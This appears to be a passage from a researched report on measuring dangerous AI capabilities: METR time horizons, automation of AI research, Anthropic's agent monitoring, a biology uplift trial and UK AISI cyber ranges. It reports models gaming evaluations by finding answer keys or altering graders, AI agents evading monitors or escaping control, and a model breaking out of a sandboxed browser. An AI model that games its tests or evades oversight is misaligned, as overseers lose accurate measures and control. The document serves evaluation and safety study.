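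On the old suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%. These two points are enough to reconstruct the curve. An 80% chance is odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. Getting from 289 minutes to 27 takes 3.42 halvings, because log₂(289/27) = 3.42. The slope is therefore:

a = 1.386 / 3.42 = 0.405

Halving the task's length adds 0.405 to the log-odds of success, which multiplies the odds by about 1.5. A 99% chance of success means odds of 99 to 1, which have a natural logarithm of 4.595. Starting from even odds at 289 minutes, reaching 99% takes 4.595 / 0.405 = 11.3 halvings, which shortens the task to about 7 seconds.

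| Success rate | Odds | Halvings from the 50% horizon | Task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 | 4 h 49 min |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 3.4 | 27 min |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 5.4 | about 7 min |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 11.3 | about 7 s |

The last row goes beyond the data, because it depends on the curve's shape far from the two points that fix it. An S-curve based on the normal distribution that passes through the same two points gives about 25 seconds at 99%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and the result would be sensitive to faulty ones. If 2% of the short tasks were faulty, even a perfect model could not reach 99%.

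Fitting one curve to tasks of every length also means that better results on short tasks can lower a system's 50% horizon. According to Lewis, changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to passes lowers its 50% horizon by about a quarter and raises its 80% horizon. The 50% horizon falls because the edited results fit a steeper curve, which crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI progress, objects to the 50% bar because few people would employ someone who got half their work wrong. METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends, so a stricter bar would give shorter horizons but a similar growth rate. That holds over many models but not for every pair. From GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 on the old suite, the 50% horizon more than doubled, while the 80% horizon rose only from 25 minutes to 27.

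How reliable a system must be to cause a catastrophe depends on whether it can try again. An attacker probing thousands of computers can fail on most of them, but a system hiding from its developers may get only one chance.

A system with a 50% success rate can fail at some tasks every time, which limits how much retrying helps. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once 99.9% of the time. With GPT-5's pattern, the chance of at least one success on a task picked at random can't go much above two thirds, however often the model tries.

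People fail at long tasks too, so one could define a model's horizon as the task length at which its success rate equals people's, instead of using a fixed success rate. The LessWrong post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* does this and puts the horizon at more than 800,000 years. If a model's success falls with task length almost as fast as people's does, the two curves meet only at an absurd length. The result shows how much the horizon depends on the choice of comparison, but it is not a sound forecast.

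### Clean tasks and messy work

Unlike most work, METR's tasks are self-contained, have clear instructions and need no knowledge of earlier conversations. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, and says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs. It found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automated tests, which a program can pass even if it is too badly written to use.

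Part of the explanation may be that reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts, which is hard to do for decisions such as which research direction to pursue, because success is vague or takes months to show. In METR's November update, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that Sayash Kapoor welcomed the move to more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

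Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two at the top of its capabilities index. The tasks come from one small research organisation, but the result is a useful check because Epoch also publishes the index.

The largest claimed gap comes from Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He uses data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, models could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an increase Naam made to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmark trends were 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI one.

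Some of that gap, a factor of 30 or 40, comes from whose working time is used to measure a task's length. An expert who knows a project well may finish a task up to ten times as fast as the outsiders METR pays. Lewis mentions that METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as its contractors on tasks taken from maintaining METR's code. If the companies' figures use expert time, dividing the gap by ten to adjust for this leaves a factor of three or four. The benchmark figure is also an extrapolation from capability indices, since METR has not measured most of the newest models. Naam's evidence that clean tasks overstate AI's abilities is stronger than his evidence that they do so by a factor of 30 or 40. He also finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted, which is a more serious problem for the trend, though five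 months is a short period.

Horizons also differ between fields. METR applied the method to other areas, such as self-driving and using a computer's graphical interface, though it had to rely on less detailed data. It found similar exponential trends, but the horizons had very different lengths, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. The software horizon is therefore most relevant to the parts of a catastrophic scenario that consist of programming or hacking. It is much weaker evidence about whether a model can guide someone through weeks of laboratory work or keep up a deception.

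### Cheating and errors in the human times

A model can pass a task without doing it, for example by finding the answer key or altering the program that marks its work. METR's June 2026 estimate of the length of task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted such attempts. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. METR did not consider these figures robust.

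If evaluators count every cheat as a success, they credit the model with work it didn't do. Treating all cheats as failures may understate the model's ability, because a model that took a shortcut might have been able to do the task honestly. Cheating is also evidence about a model's disposition, which a time horizon doesn't measure.

The human times introduce another error, because METR averages only the successful attempts. A task that most people failed can therefore look shorter than it is. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28–47%. METR, however, believes its times are too long, because its contractors lack the context an expert would have. These two errors have opposite effects on the horizons, but nobody has shown that they cancel out.

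A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, since multiplying every horizon by 2.3 moves the whole line up without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler could not rule out one bias that would change the slope. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks would look shorter than they should, and recent progress would look slower than it was.

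### Whether twice as long is twice as capable

Unlike the index, hours have a true zero and meaningful ratios. But Lewis's general objection to capability scales still applies, because hours measure the length of the tasks, and a task twice as long doesn't necessarily require twice the ability.

Lewis found that a model's time horizon grows exponentially with the percentage of METR's tasks it solves, doubling roughly every six percentage points. This is unsurprising because the tasks range from one second to 16 hours, which is about 16 doublings. If the tasks are spread evenly across those doublings, each contains about 6% of them. A model that goes from solving 60% of the tasks to solving 72% has therefore roughly quadrupled its horizon. Steady gains in score appear as exponential growth when the same results are plotted in hours.

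Treating every added hour as equal progress leads to the strange conclusion that the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was a greater advance than the whole previous history of AI. That step added 426 minutes, while all progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5 had added 293. Estimates at this end of the scale are very uncertain, and at 80% success the step is only 40% as large as everything before it. But the same problem arises with any quantity that keeps doubling, because each doubling adds as much as all the growth before it.

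Lewis suggests that the horizon grows exponentially because the time people need for a task grows much faster than its difficulty seems to. An adult recalls seven times eight in a second and a child may need a minute, but nobody would call the adult sixty times better at arithmetic. Research on how long people take to answer test questions supports him, since differences in ability tend to multiply completion times rather than add to them. If he is right, the logarithm of the horizon tracks ability more closely than the horizon itself, and progress looks much more like a straight line.

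The reply is that time is a natural unit for work. Employers pay by the hour, so doing tasks twice as long might reasonably count as twice as useful. Lewis grants this some force but thinks task length is only loosely linked to usefulness. In METR's studies of software developers, AI went from making them about 20% less productive to making them perhaps 20% more productive as the horizon rose from about one hour to about five in 2025 and 2026. Many programmers also stopped writing code by hand in that period, and the trend on the chart did not change when they did.

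The same proportional increase in time horizon may not always require the same improvement in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans about two minutes and those that take 30. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The horizon rose seventeenfold between GPT-4, at 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at an hour, but some of that rise required little improvement because it fell within the range where difficulty was nearly flat.

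Lewis suspects that the 2024 speed-up came partly from the tests, and the same may be true of METR's suite. The shortest quarter of METR's tasks are mostly single software actions, and most of the rest are longer projects made of many actions. Small gains in reliability have a large effect on long projects. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes 20 steps in a row 12% of the time, while one at 95% does so 36% of the time. Scores began to rise faster around when models had mastered the short tasks and started to complete the long ones.

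Measuring the horizon in hours or in their logarithm greatly affects claims about the pace of progress, but matters much less for a danger threshold. If a scenario requires a month of skilled work, the threshold is a month on either scale. The larger worry is that the published horizon overstates what the model could do in that scenario. An error of a factor of 2.3 in the human completion times is equivalent to 1.2 doublings of the horizon, slightly less than the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% shortened Opus 4.5's horizon by 3.4 doublings. The gap Naam reports between benchmarks and office work, both at 80% success, is about five doublings, though part of it may come from comparing experts' times with outsiders'.

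## Automation of AI research

AI R&D automation means the share of AI research and development that AI systems do, and the speed-up that results. Many researchers who worry about catastrophe regard it as the most important capability because it could improve all the others. A model that gets better at AI research could help build successors that are better at virology, hacking and persuasion, which would bring several kinds of scenario closer instead of one.

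*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) warns that regulators and democratic procedures might not keep up with faster AI progress, and that developers would have less time to put safeguards in place. Suppose a government needs two years to pass a law on the sale of synthetic DNA. If AI progress doubled in speed, models would improve as much in those two years as they would otherwise have done in four.

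The idea dates from 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that an "ultraintelligent" machine could design even better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Researchers now usually call the process recursive self-improvement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that AI agents, people and automated tests can carry it out together, without any one program rewriting its own code. But each round of improvements has to increase the capacity to make the next, so AI doing a growing share of research is not enough to show that this is happening.

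### When progress would feed on itself

Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that AI systems can drive without any growth in outside inputs, such as staff or computing power. If a company speeds up only because it bought twice as many chips, that acceleration doesn't qualify.

Their basic model has two quantities. Algorithmic efficiency, A, rises when developers need less computing power to train a model of a given ability. Capability, C, is what the resulting models can do. The pace of improvement in A is written Ȧ. Progress accelerates by itself if:

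ε(A→Ȧ) + ε(A→C) × ε(C→Ȧ) > 1

Each ε is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The term ε(A→Ȧ) measures how past discoveries affect the pace of new ones. In traditional industries it is well below 1, because new ideas get harder to find. The product measures the feedback loop through AI itself, in which better algorithms produce more capable models, which find further improvements faster.

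An explosion requires a 1% improvement in algorithms to make further improvement more than 1% faster. If the speedup is exactly 1%, efficiency keeps growing at the same percentage rate each year, and if it is smaller, that rate falls. Good's machines could therefore design better machines without causing an explosion, if each improvement was much harder to find than the last.

To estimate the strength of the loop, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite the condition in terms of research effort, R, which combines the work of people, AI systems and experiments:

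return to research × ε(C→R) × ε(A→C) > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. By one estimate, efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, which gives a return of 1. In the same analysis, multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 adds an estimated 6.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the feedback loop between AI capability and research to sustain itself, those 6.5 points must also multiply research effort by about 2.7, or roughly 15% more effort per point. The size of a point doesn't affect whether the loop sustains itself, because it appears in both halves of the calculation and cancels out.

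The actual gain seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which is about 9% per point, compounded over the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues therefore conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough.

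Other reasonable inputs change the margin a lot. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, and it describes people's work, which is only part of research effort. One estimate they cite puts researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of training models. If effort responds to people's work in proportion to that share, a fourfold gain raises total effort only 1.6 times, or 3% per point. But they also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% figure but still above the 3% figure. The gain per point is probably rising too, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

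Such an acceleration might also be brief. If software already runs at half its maximum possible speed, AI can at most double its speed. If AI improves only some of the algorithms used in training, the others account for a growing share of the computation until progress stalls. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of brief acceleration a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, so its ability to optimise algorithms could accelerate while its broader abilities did not. However, their estimate leaves out a slower loop, in which better models earn money that pays for more computing power.

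### What companies could measure

Only the companies have most of the data these calculations need. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics, some to measure the amount of automation and others to measure its effects on progress and human oversight.

| Metric | What it would record | Data so far | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI on research tests | Scores on tasks such as coding and replicating papers | Companies often publish scores | Tests are tidier than real research and mostly cover software |
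| AI, people and mixed teams | Which does best on the same tasks | A few trials | Results depend on the people and the tasks |
| Tests of oversight | How often monitors catch an AI system told to sabotage research | A few related tests | No evidence on whether a system would try unprompted |
| Tests of misaligned behaviour | Tendencies such as sabotage or cheating to get a high score | Companies often publish results | Models may recognise a test |
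| Computing efficiency | Yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given score | Public estimates | The gain may have causes other than AI |
| Staff views | Reported use of AI and time saved | Company surveys | Answers are subjective |
| High-stakes decisions | AI's part in choices such as launching a training run | Needs new surveys | Staff may understate AI's part |
| Researchers' time | Hours spent on coding, directing AI and checking its work | Needs tracking software | Hours are a poor guide to output |
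| Defects in AI work | Errors, and when people found them | Needs a way to label AI's work | Some defects stay hidden |
| Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI systems to undermine research | Some companies are building monitors | Systems may evade detection |
| Headcount and performance | Number, seniority and output of researchers | Company records, some public sources | Hiring changes for many reasons |
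| Use of computing power | The split between training, experiments, internal AI agents and customers | Company records, some outside estimates | Companies may sort uses differently |
| Computing's share of spending | Computing costs as a percentage of research costs | Company accounts | Bigger training runs also raise it |
| Permissions | What AI systems may do without human approval | Companies already make these rules | Practice may differ from the rules |

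Benchmarks are the easiest of these to obtain, but a rising score can show that automation is getting closer without showing how far away it is. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the example of CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce the results of a published paper from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and saturated the benchmark 15 months later. Reproducing a result is necessary for research, but it doesn't involve deciding what to study. Anthropic accepts that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up its own development.

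AI companies can ask staff about that speed-up directly in surveys, but people are poor judges of it. METR (2026) reviewed the survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that it provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and question framing. Chan and colleagues point out that surveys can also miss tasks AI has taken over entirely, because researchers may stop thinking of those tasks as part of their job.

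Most of the 14 metrics record automation only after it has happened, and they may not track the speed of research. If AI did nearly all the research work but people still chose the research direction, the speed of those people might limit progress. Automating that last task could speed up research dramatically but would barely change the metrics. Outsiders would also find it hard to check the figures, and a company that feared regulation could understate how much it had automated.

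### The developers' own figures

Anthropic has published the most data. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged (accepted into its shared software) in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This percentage is based on lines of code, so a line of a routine test counts as much as a line of a new training method.

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced a broader measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". That share was 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. The measure uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI "collaborates" at AL3, doing large portions of a task under close human direction, and "leads" at AL4, completing most of a task from a general instruction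 while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and Anthropic found none at AL5.

Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how staff and AI carried out the tasks, and separate copies of Claude assigned the levels. The result would be too high if Claude overestimated its own contribution.

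The levels are also ordinal, so the jump from under 1% to 26% doesn't show how much the work changed. Suppose many engineers went from checking Claude's work every ten minutes to checking every hour. If that moves their tasks from "close direction" to "supervision", the share that Claude leads could rise sharply even if the engineers finish only slightly sooner.

OpenAI uses a milestone instead of a percentage. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. The milestone depends on task length, so it can't be compared with Anthropic's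 26%, which is a share of all the company's research, however long the tasks take.

None of these figures measures the speed of progress. Anthropic has not reported a sustained doubling of its pace, and METR's estimate of 1.9 times is too uncertain to show whether one has occurred. Even a confirmed doubling would not prove that the acceleration was self-sustaining, because the companies' inputs have grown too. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

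Nobody has independently measured any of these series. METR's estimate comes closest, but it relied on Anthropic's internal data. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own employees.

### Agents with a research question of their own

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether agents could do a whole research project. They used the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One paper was about controlling the personas a language model adopts, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data receives data unlike what it was built for.

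For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, and further credit for experiments. It had to write a paper good enough for the conference, and an author of the original paper then reviewed the agent's paper.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. People fixed one software bug, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They criticised the choice of data and experiments, and one reviewer wrote that the agent had made "a huge leap" from a few failed tests to a general conclusion.

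The agents began with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' early ones. They dropped the most ambitious ideas after small tests and never started again, though both had more than half of their model budget left at the end. AI reviewers identified many of the weaknesses that the human experts later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. The core team includes Kapoor and Narayanan, who were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. But the experiment contradicted some of its designers' expectations. Of 11 collaborators who predicted how the engineering would go, nine wrongly thought the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures, although that agent used up its budget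 in just over two days.

Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's best model at the time because the company had limited the model's AI research abilities, and companies have released stronger models since then. The researchers also don't know how much progress at AI companies depends on open-ended questions. If most of it comes from improving known measures, such as training costs, agents could speed it up without being able to write a good conference paper.

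Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), interpreted OpenAI's results on its own research tasks as flat, although the company's models were improving on public benchmarks. This is one critic's interpretation of one company's figures, but it fits the pattern in the two projects, where skill at engineering did not come with research judgement.

### How most of the code can mean little extra speed

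The share of code written by AI can be much larger than the speed-up. For example, a hypothetical project takes 100 days without AI. AI then writes 90% of the code and makes the coding stage ten times as fast.

| Stage | Days before | Days after |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question and designing experiments | 20 | 20 |
| Writing code | 30 | 3 |
| Running experiments | 30 | 30 |
| Checking and interpreting results | 20 | 20 |
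| **Total** | **100** | **73** |

The project is now 1.37 times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, it would still take 70 days, a speed-up of 1.43. This is Amdahl's law. If a stage takes up a share p of the original time and becomes s times as fast, the speed-up of the whole is:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

The speed-up could be smaller still if people have to check more code. Ten extra days of checking would bring the total to 83 days and reduce the speed-up to 1.2. Human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

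Under the law, a sudden improvement could also come later. If AI made the choosing and checking stages ten times as fast too, the project would take 37 days, a 2.7-fold speed-up. Most of that gain would come after AI was already writing nearly all the code.

Anthropic's research may have sped up by more than a factor of 1.37. Its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, while the team in the example merges only 1.37 times as much, because each project needs the same amount of code as before. Either each project at Anthropic now uses far more code, or research there has sped up by more than in the example.

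Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried several economic models, and all of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion. Kwa assumed that a line of code was as useful and concise as before 2025. The gain is smaller if AI uses more lines for the same job, or writes programs that nobody would previously have bothered with. Researchers with twice the output may also have to wait for computers to finish their experiments.

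### Whether speed is dangerous without weak oversight

Some people think faster AI research is dangerous in itself, even if a company supervises its research agents perfectly and they never misbehave. The models those agents help to build could still reach a dangerous level of biological skill years earlier, before governments had stockpiled vaccines or DNA suppliers had begun to screen their customers. On this view, it makes little difference whether people or AI systems do the last part of the research. METR criticised Anthropic's February report for overlooking the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI had automated all of it.

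Others see automation as a warning sign mainly when oversight is weak. Chan and colleagues define the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight research needs and what it gets. Automation can widen the gap, because agents produce more work to check and people lose their detailed knowledge of the code. It can also narrow the gap, because agents leave fuller records than people do and AI can help inspect them. It is less worrying for Claude to lead 26% of research while the number of undetected errors falls than to lead 10% while that number rises.

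According to monitoring figures that Anthropic published and Mint reported, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform in August 2026. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those went to a person.

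These figures show how much Anthropic checks, but not how much harmful behaviour it misses. A low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor blocks too little. Chan and colleagues' test of oversight would help distinguish these explanations, because evaluators would instruct an agent to sabotage research and count how often the monitors caught it.

The two views fit different scenarios. For loss of control, the oversight gap matters at least as much as the amount of automation, because an AI system is more likely to escape control during research if nobody is watching it closely. Good supervision inside the company doesn't give the rest of the world more time to prepare for misuse. Faster research could still help against misuse if it improved defences as quickly as it improved dangerous abilities. Chan and colleagues suspect that safety research may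 be harder to speed up because its progress is harder to measure. In one week of July 2026, Anthropic used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development on safety work, though such work often needs less computing power than training a model.

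## Biological, cyber and persuasive abilities

Faster AI research is worrying largely because it could bring other abilities sooner. Evaluators test three of these directly because each could lead to a particular harm. An AI system skilled in biology could help someone cause a pandemic, one skilled in hacking could shut down a power grid, and one skilled in persuasion could swing an election or talk a supervisor into giving it more access. Scores on these tests are more direct evidence of catastrophic risk than a general capability index, but each test covers only some of the steps needed to cause mass harm.

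### Biology: answering questions and growing cells

Most biological tests of AI consist of written questions, and by 2025 the best models were outscoring experts on several of them. An uplift trial instead compares people who have AI help with people who don't. The two methods can give very different results. For example, a model that can explain why an experiment failed can't help a novice who hasn't noticed the failure.

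*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent eight weeks on five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Participants received safety training but no instruction in laboratory technique, and the staff who judged their samples did not know which group had produced them.

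The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a stand-in virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). One more success would have brought the AI group almost level and two more would have put it ahead, so the result is very little evidence that either group was more likely to succeed.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time, and a tripling about 73%.

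A statistical model that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers ran this analysis after seeing the main result, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned. If 20% of novices could do a task without AI, about 28% could do it with AI, but the true figure might be as high as 52% or as low as 15%, which would mean that AI made novices less likely to succeed.

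Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers split the work into 22 smaller steps, the share of people who reached each step was higher in the AI group for 21 of them. AI helped least with assembling DNA, where the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials.

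Hong and colleagues suggest that the question-based tests overstate the help a novice gets because experts write the questions. A novice may not know what to ask or be able to spot a bad answer. Two in five people in the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work, and those who used AI more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because it is easier to learn a manual skill by watching someone do it.

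The trial doesn't settle whether newer models help. Most of the models came out before it began, and GPT-5 arrived only on day 28. A more accurate model could raise the completion rate a lot if wrong answers held people back, but it might change little if the obstacle was unsteady hands or not knowing when a culture looks unhealthy. The upper limit of 2.62 applies to novices using mid-2025 models after four hours of training in how to use them, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case.

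The trial also left out much of what a real attack would require. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project, which made the work easier than it would be for a real group. But participants could work only four hours a day and could not study at home, which made it harder. The trial also could not test whether a group could produce something that spreads from person to person and kills many people before public health services contain it.

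Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2. It also stated that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". A trial with undergraduates cannot test this claim, because a well-resourced group could hire people who already have the skills the novices lacked. The worry is that AI might solve a problem the group's own scientists could not, and testing that would require trained scientists and much harder tasks.

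### Cyber: tasks, ranges and a moving trend

Hacking is easier to test than biology because an evaluator can run the whole attack on a computer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models on short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in one program, and on attacks against entire simulated networks.

For the short tasks, AISI uses a time horizon like METR's, but at an 80% success rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised that estimate to 4.7 months. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then far exceeded both trends.

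A revision like this changes any forecast substantially. Starting from 16 minutes, the horizon would reach about two hours after two years if it doubled every eight months, and about nine hours if it doubled every 4.7 months.

AISI could not tell whether the two newer models had begun a faster trend, partly because few of its tasks were hard enough to test them. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or longer. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them. AISI had limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, and without that limit success rates were too high to calculate a horizon. The human times are also uncertain, since experts had timed only a little over a third of the tasks.

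Cyber ranges are simulated networks that test whether a model can combine many skills in one long attack. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI paper, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two ranges. Performance rose steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used in each attempt, and the researchers saw no plateau. A failed attempt may therefore mean only that the model was given too little computing power.

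| Range | What the model attacks | Planted route | Security team | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small company network, 32 steps | Yes | No | Mythos Preview, 6 of 10 attempts (May 2026) |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial control system, 7 steps | Yes | No | Mythos Preview, 3 of 10 attempts (May 2026) |
| Zero Energy | Company network with strong security controls | No | No | GPT-6.2 Astra, 12 of 12 attempts (December 2026) |

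AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a cybersecurity test, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The test had no intended way in, so a model had to find its own. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

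### What a simulated break-in implies for a defended network

Twelve successes in twelve attempts are good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed on this network more than three quarters of the time. All twelve attempts were on the same network, so they don't show how many others it could break into.

The network was also easier to attack than AISI intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the institute's caveats, including a set-up error that let the models reach internal systems from the start. AISI had switched off one security feature for technical reasons, and the network was small, with no real users or cloud services. OpenAI's safeguards were off too. Automated software protected the network but nobody was monitoring it, which is probably the most important gap.

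Suppose, for illustration, that a security team has a 5% chance of noticing an intruder in any given hour. GPT-6 Astra's median successful attack took 42.6 hours, so it would go unnoticed about 11% of the time (0.95 to the power of 42.6). GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and would go unnoticed about 45% of the time. Both models have a perfect score on the range, but the newer one would be about four times as likely to finish before the team noticed it. A real team's chance of noticing would also depend on how much noise the attack makes, which the range did not penalize.

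Peter Haigh, of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Most of the caveats therefore apply to organisations with a good security team. They are much less reassuring for a small hospital with old computers and nobody on duty at night, especially since a successful attack by GPT-6.2 Astra cost a median of $168.

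OpenAI had already concluded that GPT-6 Astra was dangerous in the wrong hands. On 7 August 2026 it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber ability, and on 1 September it made Astra its first model at that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which is enough:

- Without human help, the model can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them.
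- Given only a broad goal, the model can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish.

This danger threshold is unusually clear because it describes what the model can do instead of giving a score, but deciding whether a model meets it still takes judgement. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws, and Astra found and used two that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, the model also broke out of a protected browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. These results are clearly relevant to the first condition, though OpenAI had to decide whether they amount to "many" critical systems. Zero Energy later provided outside evidence on the second condition, since AISI gave the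 models only a goal.

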